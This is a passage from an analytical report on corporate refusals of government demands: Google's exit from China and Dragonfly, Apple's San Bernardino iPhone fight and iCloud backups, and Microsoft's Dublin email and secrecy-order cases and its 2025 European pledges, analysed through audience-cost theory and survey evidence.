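The licence did not protect Google for long either. In 2014 China blocked nearly all of Google's services, and by 2018 people on the mainland could search with Google only through a virtual private network, which carries traffic around the state's filters.

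### What Google lost

Losses began before Google changed its site. Marbridge Consulting's *Google Ad Agencies* (2010) reported that one authorised reseller of Google's advertising said new orders in January were about 30 percent below the previous year's. Other agents claimed a fall of 50 percent. After the redirect, some partners, including the Hong Kong media company TOM Group, dropped their search agreements with Google.

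However, Google had little Chinese income to lose. Boulton's *Google Leads U.S. in Search as It Mulls Exit from China* (2010) cites an analyst who put its 2009 revenue there at $250–300 million, or 1.1 to 1.3 percent of the total. Malik's *How much will it cost Google to exit China* quotes a J.P. Morgan forecast of about $600 million in revenue for 2010 at margins of 15 to 20 percent, which implies a profit of $90–120 million. In July, Enders Analysis' *Google.cn shutdown could cost $2-4bn to 2015* (2010) estimated that Google would forgo $2–4 billion in revenue over six years. That equals 8.5 to 17 percent of a single year's total revenue, or roughly 1.5 to 3 percent a year.

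The research firm Analysys International tracked companies' shares of China's search revenue. China Economic Review's *Google's share of China search revenue in decline*, *Google loses out in Chinese search engine market* (2010) and Netimperative reported its figures, but press reports for the last quarter of 2010 conflict.

| Quarter | Google's share (%) | Baidu's share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2009 | 35.6 | 58.4 |
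| First, 2010 | 30.9 | 64 |
| Second, 2010 | 24.2 | 70 |
| Third, 2010 | 21.6 | 73 |
| Fourth, 2010 | 19.6 or 23.1 | 75.5 or 71.7 |

Google lost between a third and almost half of its market share in a year, but the market nearly doubled, to 3.85 billion yuan a quarter. Even 19.6 percent of that is about 750 million yuan, roughly what Google's 35.6 percent had been worth at the end of 2009. Google therefore gave up growth but lost little of its existing income. If it had kept its old share of the larger market, it would have taken in about $70–95 million more that quarter, in line with the lower end of the Enders estimate.

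On the morning after the January statement, Google's shares were down 1.4 percent and Baidu's were up 12 percent, according to AP (2010). Google's fall was close to China's share of its revenue, although one morning's trading proves little. On 22 March Google's shares closed less than half a percent lower, and by then Baidu's had risen about 50 percent since Google first raised the possibility of leaving, according to China Digital Times.

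Drummond himself called the Chinese revenue "truly immaterial" in a television interview quoted in ClickZ's *What's at Stake With Google's Threat to Withdraw From China?*. That must have reassured shareholders, but it also made Google's refusal weaker evidence of how much the company would sacrifice for an uncensored search engine.

### Three explanations

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, whose family left the Soviet Union when he was six, explained the withdrawal as a matter of principle. He told The Wall Street Journal (2010) that his doubts began just after the 2008 Olympics, when censorship and interference with Google's business increased, and that he saw in China "the same earmarks of totalitarianism". A second explanation is that Google was retaliating for the attack, which Brin called the "straw that broke the camel's back."

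The third is that Google was already losing in the market it left. Fannin (2010), in *China's Information Control Practices and the Implications for the United States*, gave a US commission two columns she had written for Forbes. In one, from January 2010, she called the move "first a business decision". In the other, published on 21 December 2009, three weeks before the refusal, she wrote that she would not be shocked to see Google retreat. Kai-Fu Lee, the head of Google China, had left abruptly in September, and her investor contacts suspected he knew the founders wanted to leave. The trade magazine Campaign Asia also cited inside sources who said that poor financial results had already made Google consider an exit.

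The financial results do not fit this third explanation well. Google's share of search revenue had risen in all but two quarters since 2006, and by Fannin's own testimony it grew from 15 percent to more than a third. Its share of the number of searches was much lower and falling. Tech Wire Asia's *Baidu widens search market share over Google, Bing and Yahoo in 2009* (2010) put it at 18.9 percent, down 1.8 points in a year. So Google was far behind, but earning a growing part of a fast-growing market. A company cutting its losses would hardly have chosen that moment to leave, or gone on to negotiate for a licence.

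Google's later actions count even more against the third explanation. It kept trying to expand in China, working on an Android app store known internally as Sidewinder and applying for permission to make digital maps. A former employee recalled a running joke that Google was always one quarter away from some launch there. Fannin's early prediction is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google had discovered the attack about a week before her December column appeared. The suspicions about Lee are older but unproven.

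The attack explains the timing of Google's response, but not the choice of response. Google had censored search results for four years while the list of banned terms grew, and by Brin's account it was still weighing its options when it found the attack. Without the attack, it might well have remained undecided. But ending search censorship does nothing to protect email accounts, and Google said it had already strengthened its security. Most of the activists' accounts had not been opened through a breach at Google.

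The decision also divided the company. Eric Schmidt, then chief executive, argued that Google would have more influence if it stayed, but Brin prevailed. *Did the China decision mark the beginning of the end* (Weintraub, 2011) repeats a report that the other founder, Larry Page, sided with Brin and that the defeat was a turning point in Schmidt's decision to step down. The most likely account is that Brin already wanted to stop censoring, and that the attack settled the argument in his favor, which was possible because Google had little revenue at stake.

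A fourth possibility is that Google acted to protect its reputation. In *Face-off* (Mangalindan 2010), two Fortune editors debate this by email. Roger Parloff saw courage, because he could see no payoff for many years. David Kaplan replied that a company that had advertised the motto "Don't be evil" would suffer more than its rivals if it gave in. In the previous section's model, Kaplan's argument implies that Google's commercial gain from refusing (b) was unusually large, so its refusal is weaker evidence of how much it valued the limit (v).

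Kaplan is probably right that Google had more to gain than other firms, but a small loss was not enough by itself to make a company leave. Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing together had just over 1 percent of the Chinese search market in 2009, and Microsoft stayed and kept censoring. The refusal therefore separates Google from at least one firm that had less to lose. It shows that in 2010 Google's leaders valued the limit, together with the reputation it brought, more than the profit they expected to lose. J.P. Morgan's forecast put that profit at about $100 million in the first year, to which they would have added whatever they thought the growth was worth.

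### Dragonfly

In 2016 a small team that included Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive since 2015, began working on projects for China. One was Dragonfly, a search engine that would censor results as the government wanted. The prototype blocked terms such as "Tiananmen Square" and showed only air-quality data that Beijing had approved. It also linked searches to users' phone numbers, because a 2017 Chinese law required companies to register users under their real names and store their data in China. Google had refused in 2006 to keep personal data there.

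The news site The Intercept revealed Dragonfly to the public in August 2018. Accounts differ on how much Google's own reviewers knew. Jack Poulson, a senior researcher, said the link to phone numbers had been hidden from some of the privacy team, while a Google spokesman said members of the team had been involved from the start.

Pichai acknowledged the project two weeks after the report and told an all-staff meeting that it was "exploratory". Brin also defended it, telling the staff that a new project of some kind for China came along every year or so. Poulson recalled him pointing out that nobody had complained about Sidewinder. Someone leaked the meeting to a New York Times reporter as it happened. Five days later Poulson resigned, saying he could not work for a company that would not clarify its "ethical red lines", and others left as well. Human rights advocates asked Google in a public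 letter to reaffirm its 2010 commitment not to censor search.

Strictly speaking, Google had made no such lasting commitment. In its 2010 statement, the company said it was no longer willing to censor google.cn. This described its position at the time, so a new app would not have contradicted the statement's wording. The advocates had interpreted the sacrifice as a promise about the future.

Google never launched Dragonfly. In December 2018 Pichai told a congressional committee that Google had no plans to launch search in China, and in July 2019 Karan Bhatia, its head of public policy, told a Senate hearing that Google had terminated the project. When a senator pressed him to rule out censored search in China permanently, Bhatia offered only to consult interested parties before any return.

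### Why the money already lost did not settle the matter

Whether Google should return to China in 2016 depended on the profit it could still earn there, not on costs it could no longer recover. That potential profit had grown. China had 384 million internet users around the time of the withdrawal and about 800 million in 2018.

Suppose that Google's managers valued an uncensored search engine at $90 million a year and gained another $30 million a year from customers who approved. Both figures are invented. J.P. Morgan's forecast implies a range for the annual profit at stake, with a midpoint of $105 million. In 2010, refusing would have left Google 90 + 30 − 105 = $15 million a year better off. If the profit at stake doubled along with the number of users, refusing would have left it 90 + 30 − 210 = $90 million a year worse off. Managers with the same values would then have gone back, and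 the billions Google had already forgone would not have entered their calculation.

Google permanently lost some advertising orders in January 2010, but most of what it gave up that year was future income. This was not strictly a sunk cost, because Google could hope to earn some of the income again by agreeing to censor. A company that makes this kind of sacrifice is always tempted to reverse it, and in a growing market the temptation gets stronger every year.

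The managers had also changed. Schmidt, who had wanted to stay in China, was no longer chief executive, and Pichai was keen to return. Pichai had once stopped a presentation because its Android figures left out China, saying it made no sense to ignore the biggest country in the world. But new managers cannot be the whole explanation, because Brin, who had led the campaign to stop censoring, defended Dragonfly. Someone close to him attributed his change of mind to at least three trips to China since 2016. Nobody reading the January 2010 statement could have foreseen that change, and an even larger loss in 2010 would not have ruled it out.

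The withdrawal did affect Dragonfly in one way, by giving staff and campaigners a precedent to cite against the company. Their protests made the project harder to continue. They could protest only because someone told a journalist about the project two years after work on it began.

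## Costs of backing down: Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

Giving up business in 2010 did not make it expensive for Google to return six years later. A firm that wants its refusal to last can instead try to tie its hands, for example by promising so publicly that customers would punish it for backing down. Apple is the usual example. In February 2016 it publicly opposed a court order to help the FBI get into a dead terrorist's iPhone, and six weeks later the government withdrew its demand.

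### What the court ordered

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out later that day. The FBI found a locked iPhone 5c in a car outside Farook's home. His employer, the county health department, had issued him the phone, and the county agreed to a search. Investigators already had copies of the phone's contents from iCloud, Apple's online storage service, but the latest dated from 19 October, six weeks before the attack. Hours after the shooting the county had reset the iCloud password to get at the data, after which the phone could no longer upload a fresh copy.

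Apple could not read most files on the phone without the owner's passcode. Since iOS 8, released in 2014, the key to these files has depended on both the passcode and a hardware identifier that Apple does not know, as Apple (2015) had explained to a federal court in Brooklyn in another case. The FBI therefore had to guess the passcode on the phone itself. Apple's software imposed delays after wrong guesses and, if the user had turned on a certain setting, destroyed the key after ten wrong guesses.

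On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, signed the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016). Prosecutors had requested it that day under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. The order required Apple to disable the phone's auto-erase function, let the FBI enter passcode guesses electronically instead of by hand, and remove every delay between guesses except the hardware's own. According to Apple's security guide, the phone needed about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

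Only Apple could comply with the order, because an iPhone runs only software signed with a cryptographic key that Apple keeps secret. The order allowed Apple to work on its own premises, propose another method and charge for its time. Apple estimated that compliance would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, or at most 40 weeks of one person's work. Apple had more than 100,000 employees, so its objection had to rest on something other than labour.

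The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the software would be. Prosecutors said that it would run only on Farook's phone, because a modified copy would lack a valid signature. An Apple engineer, Erik Neuenschwander, replied that adapting it to another phone would probably take minutes. Both claims could be true, because a thief would need Apple's signing key, but Apple could easily adapt the software whenever a court told it to. The FBI's director, James Comey, told Congress that he would "of course" go back to the courts in later cases.

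### Cook's letter

Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, responded to the order with an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), but he may not have wanted a public fight. The New York Times, as quoted in a forum thread, mirimir's *Tim Cook* (2016), reported from anonymous sources that Apple had asked the FBI to file its application under seal, but the government made it public. If that is right, Apple had been ready to refuse privately, and Cook made it harder for the company to back down only after the government had ruled out a private outcome.

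Cook wrote that the FBI wanted "something we consider too dangerous to create". He compared it to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks and wrote, "No reasonable person would find that acceptable." After that, Apple could not agree to build the software without admitting to customers that it was knowingly putting them at risk. *Thank you for your support* (Cook, 2016), an email sent six days later, thanked Apple's employees for backing the company. Apple's press office also circulated the email, which made it harder for the company to let its staff down unnoticed.

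The letter also had immediate consequences for Apple. The order gave the company five business days to object, but prosecutors moved to compel Apple after three because they considered its intention not to comply "patently clear". Donald Trump, then running for the Republican nomination, called for a boycott of Apple until it gave in.

Cook was careful not to promise that Apple would disobey a final ruling. He wrote that Apple opposed the order and was challenging it, and that it complies with valid subpoenas and search warrants. If Apple had lost in the Supreme Court and then written the software, customers might have been dismayed, but they could hardly have accused it of breaking its word. The letter therefore made it much harder for Apple to settle voluntarily than to comply after losing in court.

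A public promise can also change what a firm does without revealing what it values. The weak firm in the earlier model gave in when the penalty turned out heavier than expected, because holding out would have cost it $50 million. If breaking a public promise had cost it $60 million in lost business, it would have held out. Its customers would then have got the protection they wanted, even though the firm cares little about the limit.

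### A marketing strategy

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) attributed the refusal to Apple's "concern for its business model and public brand marketing strategy." It quoted some evidence for this, a 2014 page on Apple's website telling customers that Apple, "unlike our competitors", could not bypass a passcode and so could not extract data for a government with a warrant. Apple had also made a claim about audience costs itself, four months before Cook's letter. Its Brooklyn brief of October 2015 argued that extracting data without clear legal authority could "substantially tarnish the Apple brand" and do longer-term economic harm.

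Apple (2016) called the accusation "reckless and unfounded". It pointed out that Comey had told Congress he did not question Apple's motive, and that the Brooklyn judge had rejected the argument that its objection was only about public relations. Apple also said that it had produced 627 advertisements in the United States and about 1,793 worldwide since introducing the disputed encryption in October 2014, and that none of them promoted the ability to block police requests.

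That count addresses only part of the government's charge, since a company can sell privacy without mentioning the police. The 2014 web page, which was not an advertisement, did mention warrants. It seems likely that Apple's leaders believed what they said about security and also knew that it was good for business. But a commercial motive would not have made the refusal a bluff. If the prosecutors were right about the motive, they had good reason to expect Apple to resist. The motive does affect how long the limit will last, since a firm that keeps it because customers value it may drop it when they lose interest.

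The government also argued that lost reputation should not count as a legal burden. A court may not use the All Writs Act to impose an unreasonable burden, but in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), prosecutors cited a 1980 case about tracing calls. The telephone company had said that it could not operate if the public saw it as an extension of law enforcement, and the appeals court upheld the order anyway. A good argument for the government's position is that if courts excused firms because of what their customers would think, a firm could escape an order by making a strong enough public promise to resist it.

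In a footnote, prosecutors suggested that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key if it did not want its programmers to do the work. They cited a case in which an appeals court had upheld contempt sanctions against a company that failed to comply with an order to produce its encryption key. Apple took this as a threat. The footnote is the only place in these filings where the government hinted at a much heavier penalty.

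### Earlier help and the Brooklyn case

Apple had helped investigators with locked phones for years. Prosecutors said it had done so at least 70 times since 2008, a figure Apple did not dispute, according to The Daily Beast's *Apple Unlocked iPhones for the Feds 70 Times Before* (2016). Apple also gave agents wording for the court orders it wanted to receive.

Apple explained that those orders had required it to use means it already had, while the San Bernardino order required it to write new software that weakened its product. The distinction is real, but it does not cover everything Apple was contesting. In the Brooklyn case, drug investigators wanted data from an iPhone running iOS 7. Apple admitted that it could extract some data from such phones and that doing so once would probably not be a substantial burden.

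Judge Orenstein raised doubts about the law before Apple did. His *Memorandum and Order* (Orenstein, 2016) recounts that the government applied in October 2015 with an order that Apple had helped to draft. He declined to sign it before hearing from Apple. Apple's first reply dealt almost entirely with feasibility and burden, and he had to ask for its view of the law. The day after the San Bernardino order, Zwillinger (2016), a lawyer for Apple, wrote to him listing nine similar demands since October, covering 12 devices. Apple had objected wherever it had received an actual order. It had cooperated for seven years, then changed its policy in about four months, after a judge gave it a legal argument.

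On 29 February Orenstein ruled for Apple. He held that the All Writs Act does not let courts grant whatever Congress has not prohibited, and that Congress had considered but not adopted legislation requiring this kind of help. He also found that Apple's connection to the crime, the burden on the company and the need for its help all weighed against the government. The ruling did not bind the court in California. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*, the government appealed on 7 March. It dropped the appeal in April, after someone gave investigators the passcode.

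### The hearing that never took place

Pym was due to hear the San Bernardino case on 22 March. The day before, prosecutors told her that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. On 28 March they reported that the method had worked. The court vacated the order the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) examined whether the FBI had needed Apple's help. The inspector general found no evidence that the FBI could have opened the phone when Comey testified that it could not, or when prosecutors made their first court filings. But the FBI had not looked very hard. The head of one technical unit began contacting outside vendors only after a managers' meeting on 11 February 2016, five days before the application to Pym.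 He knew that one vendor was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution, and he asked it to prioritize the work. That vendor came forward on 16 March.

The FBI disputed part of this, saying that the vendor had developed the method on its own initiative. The inspector general found that inconsistent with the unit chief's testimony. The head of a different unit, which was responsible for the phone, admitted that he was frustrated when the vendor's success ended the case against Apple. He had asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" A senior official, Amy Hess, worried that the frustrated unit head had kept quiet about a solution to get a favourable ruling.

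The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2018), a digital rights group, concluded that the legal fight was more about setting a precedent than about opening one phone. The inspector general's evidence supports this for one unit chief and shows poor coordination elsewhere, but he found that nobody had concealed an existing ability to open the phone. The case shows that outsiders may misjudge a government's need for a firm's help as easily as they misjudge a firm's resolve.

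No court made Apple choose between complying and being held in contempt. If Judge Pym had confirmed her order, Apple could have appealed, and it would have faced daily fines or worse only after losing its appeals. Apple showed that it would pay for a prominent lawsuit and put up with criticism from politicians, which is a small burden for one of the world's richest companies. The government withdrew because it had got into the phone without Apple, not because it found Apple's promise convincing.

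### Do customers punish firms that back down?

Apple told the Brooklyn court that giving way could damage its brand, but offered no estimate of how much. Opinion polls suggest the public was divided. A few days after Cook's letter, the Pew Research Center asked about 1,000 American adults whether Apple should unlock the phone, and 51 percent said it should while 38 percent said it should not. Among iPhone owners, the figures were 47 and 43 percent. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that week asked instead whether people agreed with Apple's opposition to the order, and 46 percent agreed while 35 percent disagreed. The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Neither poll shows how many people would have bought a different phone if Apple had backed down, which is the loss that would have deterred it from doing so.

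A study of firms that stayed in Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine comes closer to measuring that loss. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the researchers randomly assigned 3,000 Americans to imagine being an employee, customer or shareholder of a firm that refused to close its Russian operations. They also varied how much it would cost each participant to punish the firm, for example by boycotting it.

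| Personal cost of punishing the firm | Share willing to punish |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| $100 | 53% |
| $500 | 43% |

About a fifth of the people who would punish the firm for free would not do so if it cost them $100, and about a third would not at $500. The researchers take this as a sign that the answers were more than virtue signalling. They estimate that acting on principle was worth about $250 to the average participant, but people varied widely, with a standard deviation of $2,000. Telling participants that their action would hurt the company made little difference to their answers.

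These figures are probably too high for a case like Apple's. The participants risked no money of their own, and a war is a stronger moral cause than the passcode on a murderer's phone. In the survey, 61 percent agreed that doing business in Russia was like being an accomplice of the war. An iPhone owner who switches brands also has to replace apps and accessories, so the $500 figure is a better guide than the free one. Firms whose customers can leave for free, such as search engine companies, should find it easier than phone makers to make a refusal credible.

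The study also did not test a broken promise, because participants judged firms for staying in Russia, not for going back on a commitment to leave. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz tested broken promises directly by giving more than 1,100 American adults a story in which one country invades another. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another he threatened to intervene and then did not. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

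Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in 2016 that experiments on the costs of backing down exaggerate how much people care about consistency, because some respondents dislike the threat itself. Similarly, some of the anger at a firm that refuses a government and then gives in would come from people who thought it should never have refused. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president who backs down loses less support if he says that new information changed his mind. A firm that gives in after a court rules against it has an even better excuse.

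Historical evidence supports audience cost theory less than the experiments do. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually avoid threats that would commit them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had decided them. Defenders can fairly reply that leaders who fear such costs avoid incurring them, so the historical record will contain few examples, but this also makes the theory hard to test.

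In Stephen Chaudoin's 2014 experiment on trade agreements, people with firm views on trade judged the policy and hardly cared whether it broke an agreement, while people without firm views objected to the breach. If the same is true of phones, committed privacy advocates and people who wanted Apple to help the FBI would both have judged Apple on what it finally did. Only customers with no strong opinion about encryption would have minded the broken promise itself, and they seem the least likely to give up their phones over it.

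In 2009 Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz showed consumers a company's statements about its social responsibility and reports that it had behaved differently. People thought the company more hypocritical if the statement came before the behaviour than if it came after, and they were more forgiving if the statement was abstract. This suggests that an early, specific promise commits a firm most strongly, because breaking it looks most hypocritical, and that a firm that wants to keep its options open has good reason to be vague. Cook's letter was specific about the software the FBI wanted and much less specific about what else Apple might do for the government.

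### The backups

In January 2020 Reuters reported that Apple had dropped a plan to let customers encrypt their iCloud backups end-to-end after the FBI objected. Apple could not have read these backups or given investigators readable copies. Reuters relied on six current and former officials and employees, and said that Apple had told the FBI about the plan more than two years earlier. One former employee said that Apple did not want to "poke the bear" again after the 2016 lawsuit. Reuters could not establish exactly why Apple had changed its mind, and another former employee thought it might have worried that customers would lock themselves out of their data.

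If the FBI's objections played a part, this was a bigger concession than unlocking Farook's phone would have been. An iPhone backup can include messages, photographs and much other data that the passcode protects on the phone. Reuters found that in the first half of 2019 American authorities had obtained backups or other iCloud content in 1,568 cases, covering about 6,000 accounts.

Apple did not break the promise in Tim Cook's letter when it dropped its plan to end-to-end encrypt iCloud backups. Cook had refused to build a way into the phone, but he wrote in the same letter that Apple gave the FBI data it had in response to valid demands. Customers were supposed to hold Apple to its word, but they could not punish it for dropping the plan because they did not know about the plan until Reuters reported that Apple had abandoned it.

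In December 2022 Apple announced end-to-end encrypted backups, which users have to turn on. It offered them first in the United States and in other countries from early 2023. The FBI said it was deeply concerned. Apple had made a specific public offer that a government could press it to withdraw, as Britain later did.

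## Refusing in court: Microsoft's warrant and secrecy-order cases

Apple's dispute over the San Bernardino phone ended before any appeal, but Microsoft fought American prosecutors over a single email account for more than four years. During that case, it also sued the US government over secrecy orders that kept it from telling customers about demands for their data.

### An email account in Dublin

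In December 2013 James Francis, a magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. According to Justia's summary of the case, *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), Microsoft handed over the customer information it kept in the United States. The messages were on servers in Dublin, and Microsoft asked the court to quash the part of the warrant that covered them.

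Microsoft argued that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute, gave American warrants no force abroad, and that prosecutors should ask Ireland for help under its treaty with the United States. Its stated limit therefore concerned how the government got the emails, not whether investigators could ever see them.

Francis ruled against Microsoft. According to *The government cannot compel disclosure of emails stored on overseas servers*, a commentary by the law firm Patterson Belknap, he looked to where the government would read the messages, which was the United States. Chief Judge Loretta Preska upheld his decision from the bench in July 2014.

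A company that wants to appeal against an order to produce evidence normally has to disobey it first and be held in contempt. Microsoft doubted that this was necessary in its case, but it agreed with prosecutors that Preska should hold it in contempt so that the appeal could go ahead without argument over jurisdiction. The agreement imposed no fine, but the government reserved the right to seek sanctions if Microsoft lost the appeal and still refused to comply.

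On 14 July 2016 three appeals judges ruled for Microsoft. Judge Susan Carney's majority opinion applied a two-step test from a 2010 Supreme Court decision. She first found that Congress had not given the statute's warrants force outside the country. She then held that, because the statute protects users' privacy, the conduct it regulated would take place where Microsoft would access the messages, in Dublin.

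The protection depended on arbitrary facts. Microsoft chose a data centre based on the country a user entered when signing up, without checking the answer. The court record did not show the customer's citizenship or location, so the owner of the Irish emails may have been an American living in New York. Judge Gerard Lynch, who agreed with the result, urged Congress to revise the law.

The U.S. government filed its *Petition of the United States of America for Rehearing*, and in January 2017 the full appeals court split four to four, which left Microsoft's victory in place. The Supreme Court then took the case and heard argument on 27 February 2018.

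### The CLOUD Act

By then Congress was considering a bill, the CLOUD Act, that would settle the question. In February 2018 Microsoft, Apple, Google, Facebook and Yahoo's parent company, Oath, wrote jointly to senators to support it. The act became law on 23 March as part of a large spending bill. It requires providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it.

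The government promptly obtained a new warrant for the same emails. The U.S. Department of Justice (2018) told the Supreme Court that Microsoft's "sole objection" no longer applied. The Media Institute's *TMI staff report, 4-17-18* (2018) says that Microsoft agreed to treat the case as moot if the Court also vacated earlier rulings. On 17 April the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) found that no live dispute remained. Its order vacated both the contempt finding and Microsoft's 2016 victory, so the litigation left no precedent for either side. The opinion does not say whether Microsoft then handed over the emails.

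Microsoft's support for the law was consistent with its earlier position, though it looks like a retreat. The company had argued that the statute did not authorise the warrant, and while the case was running it had been asking Congress to rewrite the statute. European customers who thought the lawsuit meant that American authorities could not obtain emails stored in Dublin had read more into it than Microsoft had promised, much as human rights advocates did with Google's withdrawal from China.

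Microsoft also gained from the new law, although less than it later suggested. The law firm Shearman & Sterling notes that the act lets companies challenge demands that put them in conflict with foreign law. They can do so only if the customer is neither an American nor a US resident and the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements.

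The European Union had no such agreement in April 2025, when Microsoft wrote that the 2018 law "guarantees our right to object" to demands that conflict with EU law. A company objecting to a demand for data in France or Ireland had to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which judges weigh the interests of the countries involved. The act did not change that doctrine, so it guaranteed European customers little new protection.

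### Orders to keep quiet

Microsoft filed its second case in Seattle on 14 April 2016, three months before the appeals court ruled on the Irish emails. It reported receiving 5,624 federal demands for customer data in 18 months, 2,576 of them with a secrecy order. Of those orders, 1,752 (68 percent) had no end date, so Microsoft might never be able to tell the people concerned. It argued that the orders violated its own right to free speech and its customers' protection against unreasonable searches.

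In February 2017 Judge James Robart allowed Microsoft's free speech claim against secrecy orders to proceed. He dismissed its Fourth Amendment claim because the company could not sue over its customers' rights. In October the Justice Department told prosecutors to justify each secrecy order individually and, in most cases, to limit it to a year. Microsoft dropped the suit within days.

Microsoft had won a change of policy, which a later administration could reverse without approval from Congress or a court. The change probably made secrecy orders shorter, but they remained common. In June 2021 Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice-president, told a committee of the House of Representatives that the company had been receiving between 2,400 and 3,500 of them a year. The figures from 2016 average about 1,700 a year.

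Even so, outsiders learned from the suit how common secrecy orders were. They could not have found this out for themselves, and neither could the customers who were subject to the orders.

### What Microsoft had at stake

Sceptics can object that these lawsuits were advertising. Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2014 was about $87 billion, roughly half of it from outside the United States. Edward Snowden's leaks had just shown foreign customers how much American agencies could see. If the Irish case cost $10 million a year, which is probably too high, that was about 0.01 percent of revenue. Even a firm that cared nothing for privacy would have paid that to reassure those customers.

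The objection holds in the model from earlier in the report. Suppose suing costs $10 million and brings in $30 million from grateful customers. A firm that puts no value on the limit still gains $20 million, so suing doesn't show whether a firm is weak or resolute. The two could act differently only after a final defeat, when they would have to choose between obeying and paying a heavy penalty. Microsoft never had to make that choice, because Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court ruled.

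Contempt of court was a lighter penalty than it sounds, because Microsoft had agreed in advance that it would pay nothing while it appealed. There is also little sign that the government held the suit against Microsoft. In October 2019 the Pentagon chose the company for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, although it later cancelled the contract for other reasons.

Microsoft's main risk was a public defeat. If it had complied quietly in 2013, few foreign customers would have known that an American warrant could reach their email. Its challenge drew their attention to the question, and Francis and Preska both ruled that the warrant could. European competitors could quote those rulings for two years until the appeals court reversed the decision. A firm that only wanted to look protective had safer ways to do it. Several large technology companies filed briefs in support of Microsoft,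 which earned them some of the credit with much less risk and no judgment against them.

That risk makes the suit somewhat better evidence than the legal fees alone would. But the suit is still evidence that Microsoft expected to gain, since a company with good lawyers and a plausible reading of the statute might have thought it would probably win.

A litigant pays for a lawsuit in stages and can stop paying by giving up, so each new stage gives a weak firm another chance to drop out. Suppose that half the firms that go to court are weak, and that a fifth of the remaining weak firms give up before each of three steps: going to the district judge, accepting contempt and arguing the appeal. The share of resolute firms among those still fighting then rises from 50 to 66 percent. If suing is profitable in itself, weak firms have no reason to drop out and the share stays at 50 percent. In Microsoft's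 case, the stages after July 2016 add nothing to the calculation, because the government kept the case going.

The low cost also helps customers. A promise to go to court is easy to believe because even a weak firm can afford to keep it. Customers who only want a competent lawyer to contest a prosecutor's demands do not need to know how resolute the company is.

### The court file

Anyone could follow the Irish case as it happened, whereas outsiders learned about Google's censored search engine and Apple's abandoned backup plan from journalists, long after the decisions. SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* lists the question before the Supreme Court, the dates and the outcome, and the lower-court rulings state which data Microsoft surrendered and which it withheld. Prosecutors had good reason to contradict Microsoft if it misdescribed its conduct. A company cannot easily comply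 with a demand in secret while fighting it in open court, because the government's lawyers would have to take part in the deception.

Court files cover only the demands that a company chooses to fight. The file in the Irish case does not cover the other warrants that Microsoft answered in the same months. Some litigation also takes place in secret, where outsiders have far more trouble checking it. In 2026, Microsoft France president Corine de Bilbao told French deputies that the company had won such a case in US federal court, over an order under a foreign intelligence law.

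### "We will contest it"

On 30 April 2025, as European governments worried about their dependence on American suppliers, Microsoft published five commitments to Europe. It promised to expand its data centre capacity there by 40 percent in two years and to put its European data centre operations under a board made up only of European nationals. It also promised that if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available", and that it would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission.

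In the same announcement, Microsoft said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to keep services running if a court ever required it to stop. *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders* (Chan, 2025), an Associated Press report, quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, saying much the same about what would happen "if we ever find ourselves losing". These plans imply that Microsoft intends to obey a final ruling.

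A promise to contest a demand gives the customer a chance of winning and some delay. The delay mattered a lot in the Irish case, where the emails stayed in Dublin for more than four years while the lawyers argued. But a lawsuit does not automatically delay an order to shut down a service. If Washington sanctions a customer, an American company that keeps serving that customer risks penalties from the first day, unless a judge suspends the order. Microsoft could keep its promise by suing at once and still have to switch the service off that afternoon. The arrangements with European partners may therefore protect customers better than the promise to sue, if the partners can actually run the software.

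Microsoft's pledge covers orders to suspend "cloud operations in Europe", but a government can do serious harm without ordering that. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States placed him under sanctions. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, and neither describes an event that would trigger the pledge.

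Microsoft had made a similar commitment in 2020, covering data rather than continuity of service. In its contracts, it promises to challenge government demands for the data of business and public-sector customers in the EU wherever it has a legal basis, and to pay compensation if it discloses data in breach of EU law. The compensation makes the promise a little more binding, but it helps only customers who find out about the disclosure, and a secrecy order can prevent that.

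| Statement | What Microsoft undertakes | If it loses in court |
|---|---|---|
| Customer contracts, from 2020 | To challenge demands for EU customers' data where it has a legal basis | Compensation if disclosure breaks EU law |
| Announcement, April 2025 | To contest any order to suspend cloud operations in Europe | Partners may run the service from code kept in Switzerland |
| Sworn testimony, June 2025 | To resist ill-founded requests for data | It must comply with valid ones |
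| Sworn testimony, May 2026 | To contest demands for data in court | No direct answer |

### Under oath

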